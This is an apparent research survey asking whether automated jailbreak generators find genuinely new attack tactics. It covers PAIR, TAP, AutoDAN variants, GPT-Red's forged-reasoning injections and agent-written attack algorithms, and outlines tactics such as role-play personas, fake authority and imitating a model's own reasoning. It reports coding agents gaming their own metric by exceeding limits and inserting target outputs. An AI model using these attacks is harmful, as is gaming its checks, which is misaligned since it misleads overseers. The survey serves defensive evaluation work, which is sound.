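A better test would give one attacker the target's real replies and another the replies of a different model. If both used the same tactics equally well, that would suggest the target's feedback adds little. None of these studies ran that comparison.

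### Attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tests these methods on much stronger models. The first version, from June 2026, covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful goals. Besides PAIR and TAP, it used the one-shot persuasion attack (PAP) and the six fixed disguises from the h4rm3l toolkit, which include encodings and role-play templates.

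| Attack family | Uses the target's replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | yes | 11.5% (901 of 7,826) | 6.1% (477 of 7,826) |
| PAIR | yes | 8.0% (347 of 4,346) | 4.3% (162 of 3,766) |
| Persuasion (PAP) | no | 3.7% (287 of 7,826) | 0.5% (42 of 7,826) |
| Fixed disguises (h4rm3l) | no | 0.2% (85 of 46,956) | 0.04% (21 of 46,956) |

The PAIR figures cover only some kinds of harm, partly because a software bug halted the run against Fable 5, so PAIR and TAP are hard to rank from the totals. On cybersecurity goals against Opus 4.8, PAIR did better, with 16.6% to TAP's 11.4%.

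Franco used a fast scorer to guide each attack while it ran. Three models from different companies (Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5) then judged each apparent success again, and it counted only if at least two found the reply harmful. This left 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. Under the revised study's stricter panel, the totals fell to 1,315 and 620.

The rates in the table count different things, because an attempt with a fixed disguise is a single prompt, while a TAP attempt is a whole search. Franco's settings allowed up to 24 prompts per goal, with three variations per prompt, four prompts kept after each round, and three rounds. But TAP's lead is too large for this difference alone to explain, since the disguises worked on at most about 1% of goals against Opus 4.8.

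Franco attributes the gap to adaptation, where the attacker rewrites its prompt in response to refusals. But most successes came within the first one or two steps, and for TAP against Fable 5, the first step produced more successes than any other. At the first step, the attacker had no replies to adapt to. Much of the advantage may therefore come from writing several new prompts for each goal, which a fixed template can't do.

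The tactics also look familiar. Franco gives five examples of successful attacks on Opus 4.8, which worked by putting the request in a more acceptable context, such as security training. These examples are selected, and Franco doesn't sort the other successes by tactic, so they could include an unfamiliar one.

In the campaign, TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity goals against Opus 4.8 but 0.4% against Fable 5. Child safety was the worst category for both models, at 27.6% for Opus 4.8 and 13.7% for Fable 5. A developer could use these results to find where its training is weak, even if it already knew every tactic in the prompts. The tests didn't include the extra filters and monitoring that a deployed product may have.

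### Sharing successes between searches

TAP doesn't share information between branches or carry it over to new goals. Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* that this wastes queries because the attacker keeps rediscovering the same things. Their program, GAP, keeps TAP's branching and pruning but adds a shared memory of successful attacks from all branches and earlier goals. Each time the attacker writes new prompts, GAP gives it the ten most successful patterns from this memory to reuse and adapt.

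With Vicuna-13B as the attacker in both programs, GAP succeeded on an average of 94.7% of 50 goals across three targets (GPT-3.5 and two small open models), compared with 82.7% for TAP. GAP also needed fewer queries, 10.8 on average compared with 19.1 for TAP. A much larger attacker model raised GAP's success rate to 98.7%. On Qwen-7B, one of the open models, GAP and TAP had the same success rate when they used the same attacker, although GAP needed fewer queries.

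The shared memory makes GAP more efficient but its successes less independent. A tactic that works on the first goal can enter the attacker's input for the second, and if it works there too, it is more likely to appear again. If GAP found a new tactic, it would spread quickly in the same way, and the file would then contain dozens of uses of one discovery. Strategy libraries, such as the one in AutoDAN-Turbo, go further and store the tactics themselves.

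Schwartz and colleagues present low overlap between prompts as evidence of "distinct and novel jailbreaks". They measured overlap with Self-BLEU, which compares sequences of words, and got 0.0063 for a dataset they built with GAP and 0.1339 for a standard set of harmful requests. About half of the prompts in the GAP dataset are harmless ones that GAP never rewrote, so the score doesn't describe the attacks alone. Even for the attacks alone, a low score would show new wording rather than new tactics. The paper's main example puts a harmful request into a story about a dystopia, which is a familiar tactic.

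## Evolved prompts and strategy libraries (AutoDAN and its successors)

PAIR and TAP give an attacker model some advice and let it write its own prompts. Other generators start from a jailbreak that a person wrote and evolve variations of it. The best known is the genetic AutoDAN, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *AutoDAN: Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*. It is unrelated to Zhu and colleagues' readable AutoDAN.

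The name AutoDAN comes from DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a series of role-play prompts that people began sharing online in 2022. In these prompts, the user asks the model to play an assistant with no restrictions.

### Breeding from one handwritten prompt

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and mixes the better ones to make the next generation. The genetic AutoDAN does this with text:

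1. GPT-4 repeatedly rewrites the handwritten DAN prompt, keeping its length and meaning but changing the wording. These versions form the first population.
2. The program scores each prompt with the same kind of loss as GCG. This requires the target's probabilities but not its gradients.
3. Each word gets the average score of the prompts that contain it. High-scoring words then replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.
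4. After five rounds of word swaps, the program mixes whole sentences. The best 10% of prompts survive unchanged. The program draws the other parents at random, favouring good scores, and about half of the pairs exchange sentences at up to five points.
5. Each of the resulting prompts has a 1% chance of another rewrite by GPT-4.

The search stops when the target's reply contains no stock refusal phrase, or after 100 rounds.

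Evolving the prompts worked well on models from 2023. GPT-4 judged that the original DAN prompt succeeded on 3.5% of 520 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the evolved prompts succeeded on 65.6%. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate rose from 34% to 92%.

None of the five steps requires a new idea. When two prompts exchange sentences, both are already rewordings of the same handwritten prompt, so the result is usually another rewording. Liu, Xu and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the search to stay close to a prompt that people already knew could work. The outputs are therefore recombinations by construction that reword an existing tactic.

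They could still have been useful to Llama 2's developer. The jump from 3.5% to 65.6% most likely happened because the model had learned to refuse DAN as written, but not other prompts built on the same idea. The genetic AutoDAN is a good tool for finding incomplete fixes like this.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also tried to measure how much the seed contributed. A simple version of their program succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 when it started from the DAN prompt and 28% when it started from another prompt of similar length. However, the other prompt told the model to act as an assistant that answers every query, which is more or less DAN in plainer words. The 14-point difference therefore measures the effect of DAN's text, and how the program would do without DAN's tactic remains unknown.

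### When descent from a seed stops mattering

A prompt's novelty depends on what it does rather than on how a program found it. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN started with no jailbreaks and still arrived at role-play, which was already a known tactic. In principle, a prompt evolved from DAN could lose the unrestricted persona and work by a tactic that nobody had described, which would make it new despite its ancestry.

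Drift in meaning is unlikely with the genetic AutoDAN. At a 1% chance per round, a line of descent goes through about one extra rewrite in 100 rounds, and GPT-4 is told to revise the wording, not the approach. All other changes come from swapping in near-synonyms or sentences from closely related prompts. Drift is more plausible in programs that let a model rewrite prompts freely over many generations, because small changes in meaning can add up.

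A vendor that suspects drift can remove the inherited tactic from the prompt, for instance by deleting the character, and test the prompt again. If it still works, that tactic probably wasn't responsible. The vendor can also ask someone who doesn't know where the prompt came from to compare it with the reference set. Until one of these checks shows otherwise, it seems reasonable to count a descendant under its ancestor's tactic.

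### What filters recognise

If prompts from one seed stay alike, a filter should be able to catch them together. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of this in *JailbreakRadar*. They ran 17 attacks against nine models using 160 forbidden questions, then added eight defences, first separately and then all at once. One of the attacks, GPTFuzzer, also mutates handwritten jailbreaks. For five of the attacks, the table gives the average share of questions on which each succeeded.

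| Attack | Starts from a handwritten jailbreak? | No added defence | Prompt-Guard only | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic AutoDAN | yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | yes | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | no | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | no | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | no | 65% | 59% | 19% |

Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta designed to detect jailbreaks. On its own, it almost eliminated both attacks that grow prompts from handwritten seeds, but it barely affected PAIR and TAP. The success rate of the study's strongest attack, a random search that also starts from a handwritten prompt, fell from 87% to zero. Chu and colleagues attribute this to patterns that are shared by prompts grown from a fixed set of seeds but absent from ordinary messages.

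That explanation is probably right about wording, but it explains less about tactics. Chu and colleagues classify PAIR and TAP as attacks without seeds, although both give their attacker models sample attacks and suggestions such as role-play, so their seeds are tactics rather than finished prompts. Since the attacker writes new text for every request, a filter has no common passage to recognise, even when the tactic is the same each time. An attack that gets past Prompt-Guard may therefore use quite an old tactic.

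GCG also shows that doing without a seed isn't enough to survive. A perplexity filter alone cut its success rate from 57% to 9%.

The success rates for PAIR and TAP under all eight defences may look more impressive than they are, because some of the remaining successes may be on questions that hardly needed an attack. Many of the 160 questions were mild, such as those about political activities or unlicensed professional advice, and the models answered 42% of the full set without a jailbreak.

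A recognisable jailbreak can even work less well than asking directly. Llama 3.1 gave a forbidden answer to 39% of the questions when Chu and colleagues asked directly, but to only 25% when they used GPTFuzzer. The model had apparently learned to treat the jailbreak itself as a sign of a harmful request.

### From stored prompts to stored tactics

The genetic AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer modify whole prompts. Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, instead guides its attacker with eight strategies, such as emotional manipulation and wordplay. Its prompts needn't share any text, but people chose the strategies in advance.

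In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to have the program build its own list of strategies. AutoDAN-Turbo has the same first author as the genetic AutoDAN, but it doesn't evolve prompts. It starts with an empty library and asks an attacker model to try 50 harmful requests using any strategy it can generate. A scorer model rates every reply.

The program then compares the scores of two logged attempts. If the second scored higher, a summariser model describes what the second prompt did differently, and the program adds that description to the library as a strategy with a name, a definition and an example. The summariser also receives the existing entries, with instructions not to duplicate them.

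The program files each strategy under the reply the target gave to the weaker prompt. When the target later gives a similar reply to another request, the program looks up the strategies filed under replies like it. If one of them raised the score a lot, the attacker uses it again. If several raised it moderately, the attacker may combine them. If none helped much, the program instructs the attacker to avoid them and find a different strategy.

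On a standard set of 400 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo had an average success rate of 57.7% across eight target models from 2023 and 2024, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming and 26.0% for TAP. Once it had a strategy library, AutoDAN-Turbo also needed far fewer queries per success than TAP, though building the library takes a great many queries.

The size of the library doesn't reliably show how much the program discovered. The library held 73 strategies when Gemma-7B was the attacker and 56 when Llama-3-70B was, but the larger library had a slightly lower average success rate, 56.4%. An entry only has to describe a change that raised the score and differ from the other entries. Because the library starts empty, the first role-play prompt to work would count as a discovery, even if people already knew about role-play attacks.

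The strategy that Liu, Li and colleagues present on their first page combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. Both are standard persuasion techniques. The earlier PAP attack, which Franco also used, drew on a list of 40 such techniques.

An experiment in AutoDAN-Turbo suggests that the strategies come from the attacker model. The program first built a library of 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B-Chat as both attacker and target, then continued with other models in either role. The library stayed at 21 for all six new targets when the attacker was kept the same. With the original target and a new attacker, it grew every time, and each of the six new attackers added between 3 and 14 strategies.

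The results fit better with the idea that each attacker model has a limited set of tactics and exhausts it. If new tactics came mainly from the target's particular quirks, changing the target should have produced some. However, the attacker model also served as the summariser in the main experiments, so a new model may have added some entries just by dividing up the same ideas differently.

The program can apparently stop finding new strategies while its library still lacks published ones. In another test, Liu, Li and colleagues let it run for 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy, and then gave it seven human-designed ones from academic papers, including ciphers and words drawn with keyboard characters. With Llama-3-70B attacking GPT-4 Turbo, the library grew from 56 strategies to 70, and the success rate rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. The seven additional entries beyond those supplied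 are probably mostly combinations, because the same human-designed strategies added only seven entries when the program received them at the start, with nothing to combine them with.

### Attacks taken from research papers

AutoRedTeamer avoids this limit by reading the literature. It starts with four human-made attacks:

- PAIR
- ArtPrompt, which draws sensitive words with keyboard characters
- a collection of handwritten jailbreaks
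- a prompt by Pliny the Prompter, an expert who publishes jailbreaks under that name

One agent searches an academic database for papers from the past year, scores them for novelty and reported success, and writes code for the promising ones. It also combines principles from several papers into new proposals. The agent tests attacks on a small set of requests before adding them to the library, and reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time. A second agent then chooses which attacks to apply to each request, using a record of what has worked before.

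*AutoRedTeamer* includes a direct comparison of human and machine contributions, with Llama-3.1-70B as the target:

| Attacks in the library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-made only | 75% |
| Machine-proposed only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

The text beside this comparison puts the combined library at 86%, which is probably a mistake because two other tables in the paper also have 82%.

The main evaluation used 240 requests, so the gap between the human and machine libraries is about seven requests and could easily be luck. Adding the machine-proposed attacks to the human ones gained about 17 requests, which is more likely to be a real but modest improvement.

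The term "machine-proposed" also overstates how much the agent invented. The appendix describes 13 attacks that the agent coded (the main text counts eight) and labels only two as novel. The others include role-play, appeals to authority, emotional manipulation and two methods credited to earlier papers. The comparison therefore shows that an agent can turn known ideas into a library about as effective as the four attacks it started with. This skill is useful to a vendor that wants to keep up with the literature, but it is different from finding new tactics.

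Even the two novel attacks are best described as new techniques within old strategies. One moves the request into another language or an obscure cultural setting. It succeeded on 48% of requests by itself, more than ArtPrompt's 40%, but people already disguised requests with rare languages and unfamiliar settings. The other hides the request in an encoded puzzle, and the library included an encoding attack, ArtPrompt, from the start.

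The best combination AutoRedTeamer found joined Pliny's prompt to ArtPrompt, both from the human-made starting set, and succeeded on 83% of requests. Pliny's prompt alone succeeded on 63%, so the pair wouldn't count as new under the rule suggested earlier, which requires each half to fail on its own.

This single pair did better than the whole human-made library that contained it, which reached 75%, so the agent evidently didn't always choose the best attack available. Against GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer's success rate fell from 69% to 12% when it picked attacks at random. A rise in success rate after a library grows may therefore reflect better selection as well as better attacks.

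### New tactics in ATTCK-R

Success rates don't measure how many tactics are new, so someone has to examine the tactics themselves. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing this than most papers. Its generator holds conversations of up to eight turns with the target and starts with a library of 12 tactics that the researchers took from pilot experiments. After each success, a model reads the conversation, looks for tactics that contributed, and adds any that differ enough from those already in the library.

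They ran three attacker models against eight targets, which makes 24 pairs. Of the eight tactics that appeared in the most final libraries, six were seeds and two were new. The new ones were "Progressive Context Anchoring", in 16 of the 24 libraries, and "Incremental Context Framing", in 12.

Rahman and colleagues name these two but don't define them. Judging by their names, both probably build up a harmless-looking context step by step until the target agrees to something it would have refused at the outset. That tactic was already public as Crescendo, an attack the paper cites. The two names are so similar that they may describe a single tactic.

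Gradual escalation wasn't one of the 12 seeds, but the planning instructions already told the attacker to escalate gradually towards its goal. The model that reads successful conversations may have recorded this instructed behaviour as a new tactic. The two additions are new relative to the seed list, but probably not to everything the program had received, and almost certainly not to the literature.

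Some rarer entries describe crimes that a user might ask a model to help with, rather than ways of getting the model to agree. Rahman and colleagues present "Phishing-Based Vulnerability Exploitation" as an example of a newly discovered vulnerability, but its definition describes using phishing to break into voting systems. Another entry is about misleading regulators with false production data. The most likely explanation is that the program recorded the subject of a request as the method of attack. The attacker in these cases was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Anyone who counted library entries without reading them would have included these as discoveries.

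As with AutoDAN-Turbo, repeated runs soon stopped producing new tactics. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as convergence on a stable set of effective behaviours, but it could equally mean that the attackers had exhausted the tactics they could generate. All three attackers were Qwen3 models, because the other models the researchers tried mostly refused to write attacks. The researchers therefore had little opportunity to test whether a different kind of attacker would add more.

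Recording which known tactics work still raised the program's success rate more than either of its other two main features. The full system succeeded on 61% of 100 goals against GPT-5.5 with a protective system prompt, compared with 55% for GALA, the earlier method it builds on.

### A generator that found none of six new families

In Failure First's comparison, none of the 39 evolved attacks belonged to any of six new human-designed families. The set-up makes this much weaker evidence than it appears that the seeds limit which attacks can evolve. Failure First's *Autonomous attack evolution first results* reports that the program started with ten seeds from five known families. Failure First's *Attack evolution lineage* covers a single run of 40 iterations, in which three of the seeds produced 74% of the offspring that the program kept.

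The six families also seem to have been an unfair test. They appear to be the ones in Failure First's *Six New Attack Families*, which concern embodied AI (systems such as robots that act in the physical world). One family uses a series of instructions that are each safe alone but harmful in combination. A program that mutates ordinary text prompts was unlikely to find attacks like these, so its failure is weak evidence of what other generators can find.

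Selection was also weak. The targets were permissive free models, and a crude scoring rule marked an average of 97.5% of attempts as successes, so the program had little basis for preferring one mutation to another. Failure First warns that none of its success rates are valid until a language model has graded the replies. For these reasons, and because the publisher has a commercial interest in the research, the result is best treated as an illustration.

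Failure First counts one hybrid as a discovery. It combined a demand for a particular output format with an appeal to institutional authority, and it accounted for 11 of the 39 evolved attacks (about 28%). But strict output formats and claims of authority were two of the five families that supplied the seeds, so the program's most original output combined two things it had been given. The targets were so permissive that each half would probably have worked alone, in which case the hybrid wouldn't count as a new tactic either.

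## Trained attackers and agents that write attack algorithms

PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo leave the attacker model unchanged and store what they learn in a conversation history or a library. One newer kind of generator trains the attacker model with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A second uses coding agents to rewrite the search algorithm.

OpenAI has worked on trained attackers since at least 2024, when it complained that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues tried to fix this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by explicitly rewarding an attacker for varying its tactics. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was also training an attacker against its browser agent (*Continuously hardening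 ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red, from July 2026, applies the same approach on a much larger scale.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained it with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The training is a contest between the attacker and a group of defender models, which learn at the same time. Each round goes like this:

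1. The program chooses a defender, a task (such as answering a question from search results) and a goal for the attacker (such as making the defender leak private data).
2. The attacker sees part of the task, writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. Besides the defender's output, it sometimes sees the probabilities behind that output.
3. The attacker submits one final version, and automatic checks decide whether it is valid.
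4. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place.
5. The program rewards each model according to the result and updates both.

The attacker earns a reward only if its final attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing to do anything.

The validity checks stop the attacker from succeeding in ways that an outsider couldn't. The attacker may change only one tool response (such as a single search result) or a few unimportant files, and an attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. For jailbreaks, the reward rises as the reply gets closer to a maximally harmful answer. Two more filters apply to jailbreak prompts, rejecting those that already contain the harmful content and merely ask for something like a translation, and those that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

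Some dubious attacks still counted as successes in related experiments. OpenAI lists ambiguous edge cases among its attackers' common tricks. In one example, the defender was told not to use certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the reply as a violation. A vendor could report this as a new attack, although it shows a flaw in the test.

GPT-Red is not directly rewarded for novelty. It has to find new attacks to keep earning reward, because an attack stops earning it once the defenders have learned to resist that attack. The attacks only need to be new to the defenders, so an old attack they have never encountered earns as much reward as an original one.

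OpenAI observed this pressure in smaller controlled runs. The attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker moved on to another. The attacker began with crude attempts to override instructions and developed more complex attacks later. Its later versions also did better against nearly every version of the defender, so it was gaining skills as well as adapting to the defender's latest changes.

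### One defender, one kind of attack

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Nothing in the reward encourages a second kind of attack while the first still works. OpenAI responded by adding many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, so that no single tactic would work on all of them. The 2024 approach instead rewarded variety directly, which can encourage attacks that are different only for the sake of it.

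To test the effect, OpenAI's researchers trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many failed on the other defenders, which the researchers take as evidence of diverse strategies. This evidence is weak, because two prompts can share a tactic and still succeed on different models because of their wording. The researchers also read the attacks and report strong diversity, but they don't count the tactics.

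The GPT-Red paper prints eight randomly chosen attacks on AI agents. At least three contain text written to look like the target's own reasoning, and several others present the malicious instruction as a technical requirement of the task. Eight examples are too few to estimate how varied GPT-Red's attacks are, but these are similar in that most imitate a source the target would trust. GPT-Red's attack on a real vending machine run by an AI agent also did this, using the old tactic of claiming authority by posing as a message from an administrator.

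People also supplied some of the ideas. Attackers in the style of GPT-Red found prompt injections that copy themselves from one email or file to the next, according to a trade press account, CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). But OpenAI's researchers had made self-copying part of the attackers' goal, so the attackers discovered only how to do it.

### Forged reasoning

GPT-Red's strongest candidate for a new attack disguises text as the target's own reasoning. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering and rely on its conclusions, so a target that mistakes the attacker's text for its own reasoning tends to act on it.

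Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) developed the same attack from a theory in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Chat systems label each passage with its source, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues suspected that models judge the source by how a passage sounds and largely ignore the label, and they designed the attack to test this. Across six OpenAI models, it succeeded on an average of 60% of 313 harmful requests, with rates from 17% to over 80%. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded on 0% to 4%.

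Two variations support their explanation. Forged reasoning worked about as well with an absurd justification (60%) as with a plausible one (63%), which suggests that the models weren't assessing the argument. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the stylistic habits of the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues also trained classifiers to read from a model's activations which source it attributes a passage to. In one test conversation, text in the style of reasoning scored 85% as "the model's own reasoning" both when it was correctly labeled and when it appeared inside a user message. Confusion about a passage's source also predicted the success of ordinary prompt injections that imitate a user. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data, success rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

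Forged reasoning probably exploits the same weakness as much older prompt injections, although the explanation of that weakness is new. The tactic also resembles earlier attacks, cited by Ye and colleagues, in which a user imitates system instructions or fakes the model's previous replies. Forged reasoning extends this impersonation to the model's own reasoning, which wasn't available to imitate until developers built reasoning models. It is best described as a new technique within an old strategy.

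The attack still exposed a serious gap, since it almost always worked on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9% of these attacks in OpenAI's tests. The two models differ in other ways, but an improvement this large suggests that developers can treat the many variations as one problem.

### What simultaneous discovery shows

OpenAI calls the attack "independently novel" at the time of discovery and notes that Ye and colleagues found it too. One discovery came from large-scale trial and error and the other from a theory about how models identify speakers, so if they were independent, the attack isn't just a product of one search method.

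Simultaneous discovery also suggests that the idea was easy to find. Fake system messages were well known and reasoning models had become common, so somebody was likely to combine the two. A developer should therefore assume that attackers who don't publish can find it too, and fix the vulnerability quickly.

On the other hand, the coincidence weakens the case that trained attackers find attacks people can't. Three researchers came up with the same idea without access to the models' weights, and their attack needed no trial and error. GPT-Red's advantage is that it can look for other attacks, in settings nobody has a theory about.

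Outsiders can't easily check how independent the discoveries were. Ye and colleagues' paper came out in March 2026 and the GPT-Red paper in July, but the GPT-Red paper doesn't give the date of the discovery. The training data for GPT-Red's starting model could also have included descriptions of similar attacks. A dated log of the first success and the cutoff date of the attacker's training data would help to settle this. Even if the two groups worked independently, both could have rediscovered a published attack, so a search of the public record would still be necessary.

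### Training on easier targets

Independent searches can also converge on an old attack. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They wanted to train attackers against models that refuse nearly everything. Reinforcement learning struggles here because almost every prompt earns zero reward, so the attacker can't tell which ones came closer to working.

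Their solution is to start with an easier target. They fine-tune the target on examples of compliance until it rarely refuses, and record how its weights changed. The attacker then trains against a series of models with weights

W = W₀ + αΔW

where W₀ is the original weights, ΔW is the change that suppresses refusals, and α sets how much of that change to apply. Training starts at α = 1. Each time the attacker's average score reaches 60 out of 100, α falls by 0.2, until the attacker faces the original model at α = 0. The size of the steps matters. When the researchers used two steps instead of five, all three attackers reached the original model and then failed against it. The method needs white-box access for training, but not to use the finished prompts.

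Results were mixed with a small attacker, Qwen3.5-9B. In one experiment, each attacker was trained to elicit instructions for a single dangerous substance from Gemma 4 31B (with or without reasoning) or GPT-OSS-120B. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 combinations of substance and target, but that rate ranged from under 1% to 61% of attempts. Training directly on the original target and a rival method called PRBO each had measurable success in only one combination. PRBO scores prompts on a weakened target, then corrects for how likely the original was to give the same reply.

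PRBO outperformed the curriculum when one attacker was trained on eight requests together and then tested on 39 new ones. It succeeded on 60.0% of attempts against Gemma and 62.8% against GPT-OSS, compared with 44.2% and 54.3% for the curriculum. The curriculum therefore seems most useful for a single difficult request. With several requests, the attacker may learn enough from the easier ones to make progress on the harder ones.

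Attackers from separate training runs arrived at similar prompts, which often cast the target as a scientific expert, professor or tutor and presented the request as coursework or research. Burzyński and colleagues acknowledge that these roles resemble known persona jailbreaks. They examined examples from one target and didn't count tactics, so the successful prompts could include less familiar tactics.

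These attackers were given no jailbreaks to copy, so the personas are new compared with any prompts supplied to the program. But the attacker's own training data very likely included persona jailbreaks, and the training method penalizes moving too far from the starting model, which makes the attacker more likely to refine a tactic it has already learned than to invent one. Removing the penalty didn't produce more variety. In two of three runs, the attacker ended up writing almost the same prompt every time, and the success rate didn't reveal this because it stayed about the same.

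### Agents that write search algorithms

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues looked for new attack algorithms instead of new prompts. They gave a coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 earlier methods, mostly relatives of GCG. The agent repeatedly reads the results so far, writes a new search program, runs it and studies the outcome. Each new program joins the collection for later attempts. The Claude runs cost little, using a $200 subscription and five graphics processors.

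The researchers gave every method the same amount of computation and the same suffix length, so a program couldn't do better just by running longer. They also kept the final test cases from the agent to find out whether an algorithm works in general or only on the examples it was developed on.

The first experiment tested attacks on OpenAI's safety filter, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The best agent-written method succeeded on 80% of held-out requests, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. The agent had developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. A separate run reached 75%.

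In the second experiment, the agent never saw a harmful request. It developed algorithms, the best of which is called v82, that make small models output random sequences of tokens, a task that offers no shortcuts based on meaning. Yet these algorithms went on to reach 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 82% for the best earlier method.

### How far the algorithms generalise

The search procedure generalised to Meta-SecAlign, but it still needs the new model's gradients and has to search for a new suffix for each task. This differs from transfer, in which the same prompt works on another model.

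The procedure generalised better to some models than to others. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) on random sequences the agent hadn't seen. For the earlier methods, it shows only the one that did best on each model.

| Model | Used to develop v82? | Earlier methods, default settings | Earlier methods, tuned | v82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | yes | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
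| Llama-2-7B | yes | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | yes | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | no | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

v82 beats every earlier method on average across the five models, but its lead comes mainly from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Choosing the best earlier method separately for each model gives the earlier methods an advantage. v82 loses on Llama-2-7B, even though the agent had used that model during development.

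Tuning the best single earlier method closed about half the gap in average loss between it and v82. Its average loss was 3.23 with default settings and 2.51 after an automatic search for better ones, while v82's was 1.85. Panfilov and colleagues warn that comparisons with untuned methods can exaggerate the novelty of a new one. Their warning seems to apply to their own safeguard result, because the 47.5% apparently comes from a method with default settings. The Meta-SecAlign result is more convincing because the earlier methods there were tuned.

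### Where the improvements came from

Panfilov and colleagues traced how each algorithm descended from earlier ones and concluded that most of the progress was recombination and tuning. The ancestry of v82 is typical. The agent first combined ADC with LSGM. ADC searches over weighted mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows each mixture to a single token, while LSGM rescales gradients as they pass back through the model. The agent then merged two variants of ADC and tried 46 more versions that differed only in their settings. The best of these was v82.

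The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape a local optimum, a point where every small change makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. For example, some versions randomly replaced a few tokens whenever the search stopped improving.

Even these ideas are new only if the baseline is fairly generous. The best safeguard algorithm uses iterated local search, which alternates between improving a solution and disrupting it. Optimisation researchers had described that technique by 2003. New ideas also weren't always the most useful. In the random-token experiment, the versions with new escape mechanisms reached losses of 0.37 and 0.90 during development, while v82 reached a lower loss of 0.12 without them.

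Some of the apparent progress was cheating. After about 95 versions in the first safeguard run, the agent began to exceed the permitted suffix length, search for lucky random starting points and reuse its previous best suffix. The development loss fell sharply, but the gains disappeared on the held-out requests. Another agent, running on GPT-5.5, found that it could put the desired output directly into the input, and the researchers told it to stop. Both agents' tricks could have been mistaken for discoveries without held-out tests and a person reading the code.

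### How much the agents owed to earlier methods

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both did much worse when they started with only GCG than with the full library. Opus 4.6's loss was 2.12 with only GCG and 0.12 with the full library, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03 and 1.06.

Opus 4.6's loss of 2.12 was still lower than the 3.78 that the strongest published method had on the same task with default settings. Tuning lowered that method's loss to 1.70. Opus 4.6 started from GCG and had help from an attack it found online.

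Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, also converged. They separately combined ADC with LSGM and adjusted the same three settings. This is much weaker evidence than the simultaneous discovery of forged reasoning, because both agents had the same library and goal. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the shared algorithm is a local optimum. However, the two safeguard runs with Opus 4.6 produced quite different algorithms, so runs with a common starting point don't always converge.

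Panfilov and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, partly because their set-up made the agent run a complete attack to test each idea. The argument is plausible, and more capable agents have appeared since Opus 4.6. This is a good reason to repeat the experiment with a more flexible set-up, but it isn't evidence that the agents would produce new ideas.

A new algorithm doesn't imply a new tactic either. The algorithm got better at finding strings, but many of v82's suffixes against Meta-SecAlign contain readable fragments that resemble prompt injections written by people.

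### Agents that investigate why attacks work

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar research loop to look for weaknesses in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Before the system writes an attack, it must state why the attack should work and what observation would prove that explanation wrong. It counts a weakness only after at least three tests have confirmed the explanation and at least one attack has succeeded. These requirements make it harder to invent an explanation after an attack succeeds by luck.

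The system confirmed 117 weaknesses across 18 combinations of target model, agent software and test scenario. The researchers sorted the weaknesses into eight families, most of which are familiar. The largest family, false claims of authorisation, has 29 entries and appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations. The next largest, with 23 entries, covers attacks that split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Others include fictional framing and innocent-sounding purposes.

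With one attempt each, attacks based on the stored explanations succeeded on an average of 47.0% of held-out tasks, compared with 32.8% for the best rival generator. But in one of the three scenarios, the published benchmark's own attacks did slightly better than the new ones.

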